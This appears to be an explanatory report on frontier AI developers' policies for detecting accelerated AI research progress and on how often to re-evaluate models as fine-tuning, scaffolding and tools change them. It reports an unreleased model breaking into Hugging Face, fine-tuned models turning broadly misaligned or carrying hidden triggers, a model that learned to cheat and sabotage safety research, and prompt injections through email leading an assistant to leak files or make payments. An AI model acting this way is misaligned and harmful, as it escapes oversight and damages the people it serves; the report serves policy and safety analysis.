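| OpenAI | 5 times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | After several months at the faster pace |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantial" | Historical rates | After a model has contributed to the speed-up |

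A May 2026 critique on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that OpenAI's one-fifth criterion would trigger too late and that nobody could measure it.

The first objection is largely right. OpenAI itself labels the criterion a lagging indicator. If "several months" means four, a developer producing a new generation every four weeks would have built about four generations before meeting the criterion. The wait is longer if progress speeds up gradually. A developer whose pace doubles every year would reach Anthropic's factor of two after 12 months and OpenAI's factor of five after about 28, and would then have to sustain at least that pace for another four months to meet OpenAI's criterion. Between reaching Anthropic's threshold and meeting OpenAI's, the developer would make about as much progress as it would have made in six years at its original pace.

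OpenAI does have other thresholds that might be reached before the fivefold speed-up. One is a superhuman research scientist. Another is a lower level, "High", for models that help each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, and OpenAI requires stronger security for those models. The fivefold speed-up would be a bad threshold on its own, but it works better as a backstop in case the company has misjudged its models' research ability.

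The objection about measurement is weaker, although OpenAI does leave the baseline unclear. It previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released o3 in April 2025, so the step from o1 to o3 took either 14 or 31 weeks, depending on whether we count to the announcement or the release. A fifth of that is about three or six weeks.

A fivefold speed-up would be hard to miss. The step from o1 to o3 was a gain of 6.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Gaining that much every four weeks would mean about 28 points in four months, or 85 in a year. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for recent models are a little over 5 points wide, so a gain of that size would be too large to put down to measurement error. A twofold speed-up is much harder to establish, as Anthropic's experience shows, so a company that wants an early warning has to accept less certainty that progress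 has sped up.

### When Anthropic met its threshold

In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR also found that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it.

Anthropic gave more attention to the pace of progress in its next report, published in August. It said leading indicators showed that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, which did not meet the threshold. But SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

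Brinsa recounts that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

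Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the dispute was about whether an early warning should have gone off.

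A gap of 0.03 is too small to be meaningful when the confidence interval around METR's later estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had to be 95 per cent sure of a doubling before it acted, the whole interval would have to be above 2, and the pace might have to be closer to three times the baseline. If it acted as soon as the interval included 2, it would sometimes raise a false alarm. The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be that progress has doubled.

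The company's public position then changed quickly.

- In late September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.
- On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, which warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it amended the prospectus to admit that this had already happened in the past, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
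- On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.
- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but that this was uncertain.
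- On 10 November, it amended the prospectus again and said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Anthropic could make the second statement because its policy covers a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Including expected doublings is useful because, by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind the tested models is months old and the company may already be using them to build their successors.

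However, outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but couldn't describe them, because Anthropic had redacted them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wasn't reading securities filings could easily have missed the news.

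Anthropic also writes the threshold and decides whether the threshold has been met. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have been the main source of information about their own technology and its risks. Under the policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final judgement on risk assessments. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

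In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if they have technically crossed it but nothing seems wrong. Anthropic narrowed its definition on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thinks it may have crossed the threshold. There's no evidence that Anthropic did this to avoid crossing, and four months later it declared the threshold met even though the published data didn't force it to. Still, having an outside body set the definition and keep it fixed would remove doubt about a developer's motives.

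### What Anthropic has to do next

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy lists what the company plans to do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by AI systems
- systematically assess its models' tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings
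- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug bounty programmes combined
- publish its progress and findings in risk reports, subject to outside review.

Anthropic warned investors that, as it relies more on Claude for research, it could lose sight of some processes, and people might find them difficult to understand and control. Complete logs would let staff reconstruct what happened. But a company producing research twice as fast also has twice as much to check, so it would have to rely on AI for much of the checking.

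Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse the models, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If AI did much of the research behind the argument, the developer should consider whether the AI might have manipulated the evidence.

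Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards alone, but it makes two promises that depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk. Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless. That may be the most dangerous situation, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

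Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Both promises depend on that term, as does its duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, with reviewers seeing everything the company can legally share. But in November Anthropic based its decision on its overall pace and on future models, so a strict reader could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model. The promise about being in the lead also covers a model it will "imminently develop", but the review duty has no such wording. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

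### Proposals to limit the pace

All three thresholds call for a developer to respond to faster progress, but none sets a permanent speed limit. Amodei argued for slowing down in an essay on 12 September, while METR was still working inside the company. Anthropic had already said in a report that an effective way to slow the technology would probably be good. The Council on Foreign Relations agreed with the report's warning but thought Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology.

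On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause gives the public and the company's safety staff more time before customers get the models. But it does not by itself slow research, because the company can still use its newest models internally.

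Another of Amodei's proposals does address internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer could build a successor in four months with the help of its new model, or in eight months with its previous one. If it had to wait three months, it could do three-eighths of the work with the previous model during the wait and the rest with the new model in another two and a half months, so the successor would take five and a half months instead of four.

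A fixed wait would slow progress relatively little at today's pace but considerably during a runaway acceleration. If a developer could build the next model in one month using the newest model, or in two months using the previous one, it would finish the next model with the previous one's help before the wait was over. The newest model would never help build its immediate successor, and progress would be half as fast as it could be. Applying the wait also doesn't require measuring acceleration, only judging whether one model is much stronger than another.

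That judgement could still be difficult. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a developer could release a series of slightly stronger models to its researchers and never have to wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the strongest model that had completed the wait.

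## How often to evaluate again

A developer that knows its models are improving faster still has to decide when to test them again. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition that requires a new test. A calendar trigger is a date, such as six months after the last evaluation. A measured trigger is a stated increase in capability, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute. An event trigger is an occurrence such as a release, a new tool or a serious incident.

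### How the triggers respond to faster progress

Of the three, only a measured trigger automatically brings the next evaluation forward when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a trigger set at fourfold growth calls for an evaluation about every 7.6 months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, and the same trigger calls for one about every 3.8 months.

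Evaluating on a fixed schedule keeps the time between evaluations constant but lets the amount of progress vary. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the ordinary pace and ninefold at double that pace.

| Growth in effective compute | Time until a fourfold trigger fires | Growth allowed by a six-month calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year | 7.6 months | 3 times |
| 81 times a year | 3.8 months | 9 times |

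Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment once a model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute on tests in risky domains, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no better way to measure their effect. The two limits coincide when effective compute grows 16-fold a year. Growth is ordinarily slower than that, so the six-month limit comes first, but the fourfold limit would come first if the pace doubled.

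A trigger for re-evaluation can miss capability gains that its measure doesn't capture. For instance, a trigger based only on pretraining loss would not have fired between GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a mix of data that included coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

Event triggers respond to a faster pace only if the events become more frequent. A developer that releases a model after every doubling of capability will test more often as progress speeds up. But if it keeps its best models for its own researchers, a trigger based on public releases may not fire for a long time. Event triggers are better at catching jumps. When the company in the earlier example let its model pay invoices, neither a calendar nor a measure of the model's ability would have prompted a new assessment that day.

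### The longest safe interval

Suppose a model passes its evaluation today, and the threshold is *M* times its present level of capability. If capability doubles every *D* months, the developer's models will reach the threshold in *D* × log₂(*M*) months. By then the developer must have finished another evaluation, which takes *E* months, and built the safeguards, which takes *R* months. The longest it can wait before starting the next evaluation is therefore:

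Longest interval = *D* × log₂(*M*) − *E* − *R*

If the threshold is four times the present level and capability doubles every four months, the models will reach it in eight months. If evaluation takes one month and building safeguards takes three, the developer can wait four months before evaluating again. It will then finish testing at month five and have the safeguards ready at month eight, when the models reach the threshold.

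If capability doubles every two months instead, the models reach the threshold in four months. Doubling the pace cuts the interval before the next evaluation from four months to zero, because the response time stays the same. These two cases are close to Anthropic's example, where capability doubles about every 3.8 months at ninefold annual growth and about every 1.9 months at 81-fold growth.

A developer can regain some of the time between evaluations. If it builds the safeguards in advance, so that *R* is zero, it can wait three months even at the faster pace. It could also begin responding earlier, when its models are a factor of 16 below the threshold, which would allow four months. Both options cost money, and the developer may protect models that turn out to be harmless.

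The formula gives a deadline, and repeating the same interval would be a mistake. In the slower case, the models are only one doubling below the threshold when the second evaluation starts. The developer needs all four remaining months to respond, so it has to start building safeguards as soon as that evaluation ends, even if the models pass again. Waiting another four months for a third evaluation would be too late.

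The calculation also assumes that growth is smooth. If the doubling time falls from four months to two just as the second evaluation starts, the models reach the threshold at month six and the safeguards are two months late. New tools or fine-tuning can cause a sudden jump that takes a model past the threshold between evaluations, however short the interval.

It also assumes that the developer can measure the margin. If the threshold is only twice the present level, rather than four times, the models will reach it at month four, on the day the second evaluation begins. Whenever a developer overestimates the margin by a factor of two, the models reach the threshold one doubling time earlier than expected. Many evaluations don't express the margin as a multiple. For example, a model that answers 20 per cent of the questions on a weapons test could be just short of being useful to an attacker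 or a long way off.

### Anthropic's intervals and its buffer

Anthropic had problems with both the short interval and the unmeasured margin in the first year of its policy. The first version required evaluations every three months. It also included a buffer, so that a model that passed should be at least a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level.

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Its staff had used the time to improve elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

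The three days hardly mattered, because effective compute grows by less than 2 per cent in that time at the ordinary pace of ninefold a year. The extension from three months to six mattered much more, because it raised the growth between evaluations from about 1.7-fold to threefold at that pace, and from threefold to ninefold at double the pace. But Anthropic had a real reason for the extension. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and testing a model badly every three months could be worse than testing it well every six.

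The sixfold buffer was a more serious problem. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

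Under the formula, how long Anthropic could wait depended heavily on that number. If the response time is four months, as in the examples above, a true sixfold margin and ninefold annual growth would allow a wait of 5.8 months, so a six-month interval would be slightly too long. If the margin were really threefold, Anthropic could wait only two months. With 81-fold annual growth, even a true sixfold margin would allow less than a month.

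The 2025 policy dealt with the uncertainty partly by requiring evaluators to make informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round through further training and better elicitation. If a model was only just below a threshold, the responsible scaling officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This rule is sensible because it makes the interval between evaluations depend on how close the model is to the threshold.

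Anthropic also aimed to finish testing within about a month of the trigger. Suppose the sixfold buffer had been accurate and training had continued during the tests. After a fourfold increase, the models would need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach the danger level, which would take 2.2 months at the ordinary pace and 1.1 months at double the pace. A month of testing would leave about five weeks to build safeguards in the first case and three days in the second. The policy did provide for pausing training if the safeguards weren't ready, which would stop the model from improving while staff built them.

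When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research. Anthropic therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, even if it thought the model was below the threshold.

The Anthropic policy in force since July 2026 builds on that idea by requiring analyses of significantly more capable models between Risk Reports. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly.

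The 30 days run from the date of Anthropic's determination, not from the day staff start using the model. If staff start on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 1 May, it can publish as late as 31 May. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also review whether decisions to use such models since the previous report still seem reasonable. This gives it a reason to decide carefully, but a later review can't undo any harm done in the meantime.

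The current policy has no fourfold trigger. Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", which lets it account for improvements that effective compute misses. But the interval no longer shortens automatically when progress speeds up. The policy doesn't stop Anthropic from testing its models much more often than it publishes reports.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind evaluates models mainly in response to events and changes in capability. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first deploying it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases. It assesses a later version if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To check for this, staff usually compare versions after each round of post-training (training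 after pretraining), using general benchmarks and sometimes short versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. If the rate of progress suggests that this safety buffer is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. Of the three companies' current rules, this is the closest to the interval formula, because the rate can directly affect when Google tests. But Google only reserves the right to make these changes, and it doesn't state how large the buffer is or how fast progress would have to be before it acted.

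OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also ties evaluation to events. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer apply as a result. Smaller updates count if they improve capability unexpectedly much, though OpenAI has to do some testing to find that out.

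OpenAI's experience with its Astra model shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. The evidence had changed in that time, even though the model may not have changed much. A worrying result is therefore a good trigger for another evaluation, and a six-month schedule would have been too slow here.

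A trigger can also fail because a developer underestimates its model. In July 2026, during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only to models a developer already considers dangerous offers little protection against such a mistake.

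OpenAI responded with continuous monitoring, which it now requires whenever it uses reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used. Monitoring is much faster than any schedule of evaluations, but it detects only what a model is doing. OpenAI would still need evaluations to discover what the model could do if someone made a serious effort, including dangerous abilities that nobody had used yet.

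OpenAI has since moved towards testing at each stage of a model's development. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules cover the period when a model is powerful but not yet public, which release-based triggers miss.

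### Legal intervals

The law mostly regulates how often developers update their documents. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Act's duties for these companies have applied since August 2025, and The Next Web reported a year later that the European Commission could now fine these companies and inspect their models.

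OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet the European code and California's SB 53. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports it prepares under the code for its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It updates a report sooner if it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after further training or a serious incident.

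The six-month check matters less as releases speed up. If OpenAI released a better model every four months, it would write a new report each time, and a model might no longer be among its most capable when its own report was due for an update. But customers often keep using older models. If criminals found a new use for one after 18 months, OpenAI would have to notice the change in risk without the six-month check, which would no longer cover that model.

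SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. They must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires an annual review.

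| Policy or law | Calendar | Event or change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier internal one |
| Google | Review of the framework at least once a year | First external deployment; material gains in later versions |
| OpenAI, own policy | No fixed interval for testing models | Planned release; major internal agent; significant change in deployment |
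| EU code, as applied by OpenAI | Decision on updating reports every 6 months; review of the framework every 12 | Evidence that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| SB 53 | Review of the framework every year; summaries on internal use every 3 months by default | New or substantially modified model |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Review of safety plans every year | Safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours |

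The annual reviews check whether a company's rules are still suitable, and a company could pass one without testing any models. A year is also a long time to leave rules unrevised. At double Anthropic's ordinary pace, a framework written in January would apply the following January to models with 81 times the effective compute.

SB 53's quarterly summaries are more frequent, but they cover only the assessments a developer has carried out. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. These deadlines help officials respond to harm that has already begun, while re-evaluation is useful mainly because it can happen before harm begins.

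### Quick tests and thorough tests

Testing more often usually means testing less thoroughly. OpenAI's policy distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations", which the company runs on every covered model before deployment, from "deep dives", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, an outside evaluator, or a biology laboratory study. OpenAI says it needs the automated tests because advances in reasoning let it release better models more often. Faster progress therefore pushes developers towards quicker tests at a time when mistakes are becoming more harmful.

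Whether quick tests are good enough depends on why they miss dangerous models. Suppose a developer runs a quick test every month, and each test has an even chance of detecting a dangerous model. If the misses are random, the developer will discover the danger after 1.5 months on average, because the first test comes after an average of half a month and detection takes an average of two tests. That is much sooner than the four-month average for a thorough test that never fails but takes a month and starts only every six months.

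But the misses may not be random. Suppose instead that the quick test always detects half of dangerous models and never detects the other half, perhaps because those models need a kind of scaffolding that the test doesn't use. Repeating the test every month, or even every day, wouldn't help detect the second half. The thorough test would find them after four months on average. Using both tests would bring the average detection time across all dangerous models down to 2.25 months.

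Systematic misses are the more realistic worry, because evaluators tend to reuse the same questions, scaffolds and prompts. Anthropic's evaluations, for example, lacked some elicitation techniques. Running them twice as often would have repeated the same weakness, so allowing more time was defensible, although a quick test between the thorough ones would have left less capability growth unchecked.

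Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a quick test wrongly flags a safe model 5 per cent of the time, a developer that runs it monthly has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with about 10 per cent if it runs the test twice a year. Each alarm might lead to a month of expert work. After too many, staff could be tempted to raise the threshold for an alarm or to stop taking alarms seriously.

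Under OpenAI's policy, if a model stays below the warning level on every automated test, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. A blind spot in the automated tests could then prevent the deep dive that would have revealed it. OpenAI intends to run periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but the policy doesn't specify how often. A fixed date would help because the deep dive would then happen even if the automated tests had missed something.

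Some thorough tests can't keep up with rapid progress. If a laboratory study takes four months and capability doubles every two, the developer's best model will be four times as capable as the one in the study by the time the results arrive. The developer could still use the results to check whether its quick tests were right about the older model. But it would have to either add safeguards to the new model without waiting for proof that they were necessary, or stop training until the study was finished.

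## What fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding change after an evaluation

A better scaffold, a round of fine-tuning or a new permission can each change a deployed system's risk profile with very little money or effort, and each makes a different kind of evaluation out of date. The scaffold lets the model do more, the fine-tuning may weaken its refusals or alter its behaviour, and the permission gives it access to more of the world, such as an inbox or a bank account.

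### More capability from the same model

A better scaffold and a better search tool are hard to compare because they help with different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts such techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement on a test.

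To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, researchers measure a model's score with and without the technique. They then estimate how much training compute a model would need to match the higher score without the technique, and divide that by the original model's training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations does as well on a maths test with a calculator as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations does without one. The calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

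| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: the model learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: the model learns to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting: the prompt includes some solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
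| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS: a scaffold that has the model try several approaches and review its failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |

Most of these are lower bounds, because the researchers knew only that a smaller model with the technique had beaten a larger one without it. For example, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold outscored GPT-4 with basic prompting on the coding test, and GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train.

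If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a gain of 5 equals about nine months of ordinary progress on the test used, and a gain of 20 equals about 16 months. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, that would be under $500,000 or under $5,000. Far more people can afford these sums than can afford to train a leading model.

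The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, and people who invent a technique tend to test it where it works well. A gain can also be huge because extra training compute barely helps on the test used. One extrapolation, for fine-tuning and majority voting on a maths test, gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. The measure doesn't work for tasks that no unaided model could do, such as browsing the web.

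Even a fivefold gain would use up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. But competent evaluators already use the techniques they know about, so the buffer has to cover only techniques invented after the evaluation and wasn't necessarily far too small. Davidson and colleagues recommend both testing with the best techniques available and keeping a buffer.

### More computation for each task

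Recent measurements focus on inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to do a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, using the same scaffold and prompts for each model. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

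Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a model was running out of room for its earlier work, the scaffold replaced that work with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Only one of the experiment's two versions gave the model feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's existing data from two sets of hacking tasks.

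Scores on several of the tests, including those for mathematics and expert knowledge, kept rising well beyond the usual token limits, while scores on others rose less. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates on software tasks rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. About 8 per cent of the hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens to solve, and some needed 50 million.

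Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate both the level of capability and its rate of change. Suppose an old model scores 30 per cent with a small budget and 35 with a large one, while its successor scores 40 and 60. The gain is 10 points with the small budget and 25 with the large one.

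Telling a model whether each answer is right makes the test easier, but how realistic this feedback is depends on the threat. A hacker usually learns quickly whether a break-in has worked. Someone who follows a model's advice on growing a pathogen might wait weeks to find out, so test results obtained with instant feedback are less relevant to biological weapons.

More computation can also take a model past a dangerous point quite suddenly. One of AISI's hacking tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the tested models could carry out the attack.

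Partial progress is much smoother. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this kind of network attack and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in inference compute and showed no plateau. Suppose a model completes 16 of 32 steps with 1 million tokens, 24 with 10 million and all 32 with 100 million. If the intruder can steal the data only at the last step, most of the danger comes with the final tenfold increase.

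Scaffolds are harder to compare, because researchers often change the model at the same time. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes a test in which several scaffolds run the same model on the same hacking challenges with the same time limits. The test uses a mid-level model because a leading one would solve the easier challenges with any scaffold, which would hide the differences between scaffolds. This is a good way to rank scaffolds, but the best models might gain more or less from them. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from such techniques.

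### Weaker refusals and wider changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe without changing its abilities much. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to break down its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less severely.

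A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters to teach it the house style might also make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. The developer's test of refusals would then be out of date. The developer's test of dangerous capabilities should remain more accurate if the evaluators used a version of the model that didn't refuse.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

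The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. A model didn't become broadly misaligned when the user in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could have tested that version thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

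These experiments show that a narrow change can have broad effects, but not how often this happens in ordinary business use. Betley and colleagues chose the training data and questions partly to reveal the effect, and the effect was weaker in some other models. Later in 2025, work at Anthropic came closer to real development. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on several tests of misalignment rose sharply, and it sometimes tried to sabotage safety research.

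Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour. But the developer has to notice the problem first, so it is worth running a short set of behaviour tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the dataset is small or seems harmless.

### An assistant with email, code and payments

The company in the earlier example gave its model two tools on the same day, one for sending email and one for paying invoices. Adding tools one at a time shows which tests each one makes out of date. Suppose an accountancy firm's AI assistant drafts letters from documents that staff paste in, and an employee reads every draft. The developer has tested the model's knowledge, its refusals and its hacking ability without tools.

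In February the firm lets the assistant read and send email. Previously only employees could give it text, but now anyone who knows the firm's address can. The refusal tests covered only attacks by the user, so they poorly predict what happens when a stranger hides instructions in an attachment. The firm also needs new privacy tests, because the assistant can now email confidential information to outsiders before an employee sees the message. The developer's knowledge tests are still valid.

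In June the assistant starts running code. The developer tested its hacking ability without tools, so those results no longer show what it can do. The February email tests are out of date too, because a hidden instruction that could once only make the assistant write a bad email might now make it run a program that searches the firm's files. If that program can reach the internet, it could send the files out without using email, and a rule that staff must approve outgoing messages wouldn't stop it.

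In November the firm lets the assistant pay invoices. The assistant may be as good at ignoring hidden instructions as it was in October, but each failure now costs more and the money is sent immediately. The firm has to reassess how severe a failure would be, decide whether the old failure rate is still acceptable, and check that someone can stop a payment in time.

Suppose the firm receives 200 emails with hidden instructions every month, and one in 1,000 succeeds. The firm would then face an average of 2.4 successful attacks a year at every stage, but the losses would differ greatly from stage to stage.

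| From | New access | Tests now out of date | Loss per successful attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Email | Refusals, privacy | $2,000 | $4,800 |
| June | Running code | Hacking without tools, email safeguards | $20,000 | $48,000 |
| November | Payments | Severity, acceptable failure rate, emergency stops | $100,000 | $240,000 |

Between January and December, the expected annual loss rises from zero to $240,000, an average of $20,000 a month. But it rises in only three of those months, and 80 per cent of the increase comes in November. By the end of October, the rise has averaged $4,800 a month. An assessor who extrapolated that rate would forecast an expected annual loss of $57,600 by the end of December, less than a quarter of the true figure.

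Much of the change caused by tools and fine-tuning comes in steps like these, which an average rate describes badly. But the firm's managers chose each step, and they could have made the last one much smaller. If the assistant could pay out only $1,000 a day without approval, and staff noticed any attack within a day, the payments tool would raise the expected annual loss from $48,000 to $50,400.

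Testing each tool separately isn't enough, because email and code together allow attacks that neither allows alone. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since three tools can be on or off in eight combinations and ten tools in 1,024. A practical alternative is to test the assistant with every tool it is likely to get over the next year, then reassess before adding any others.

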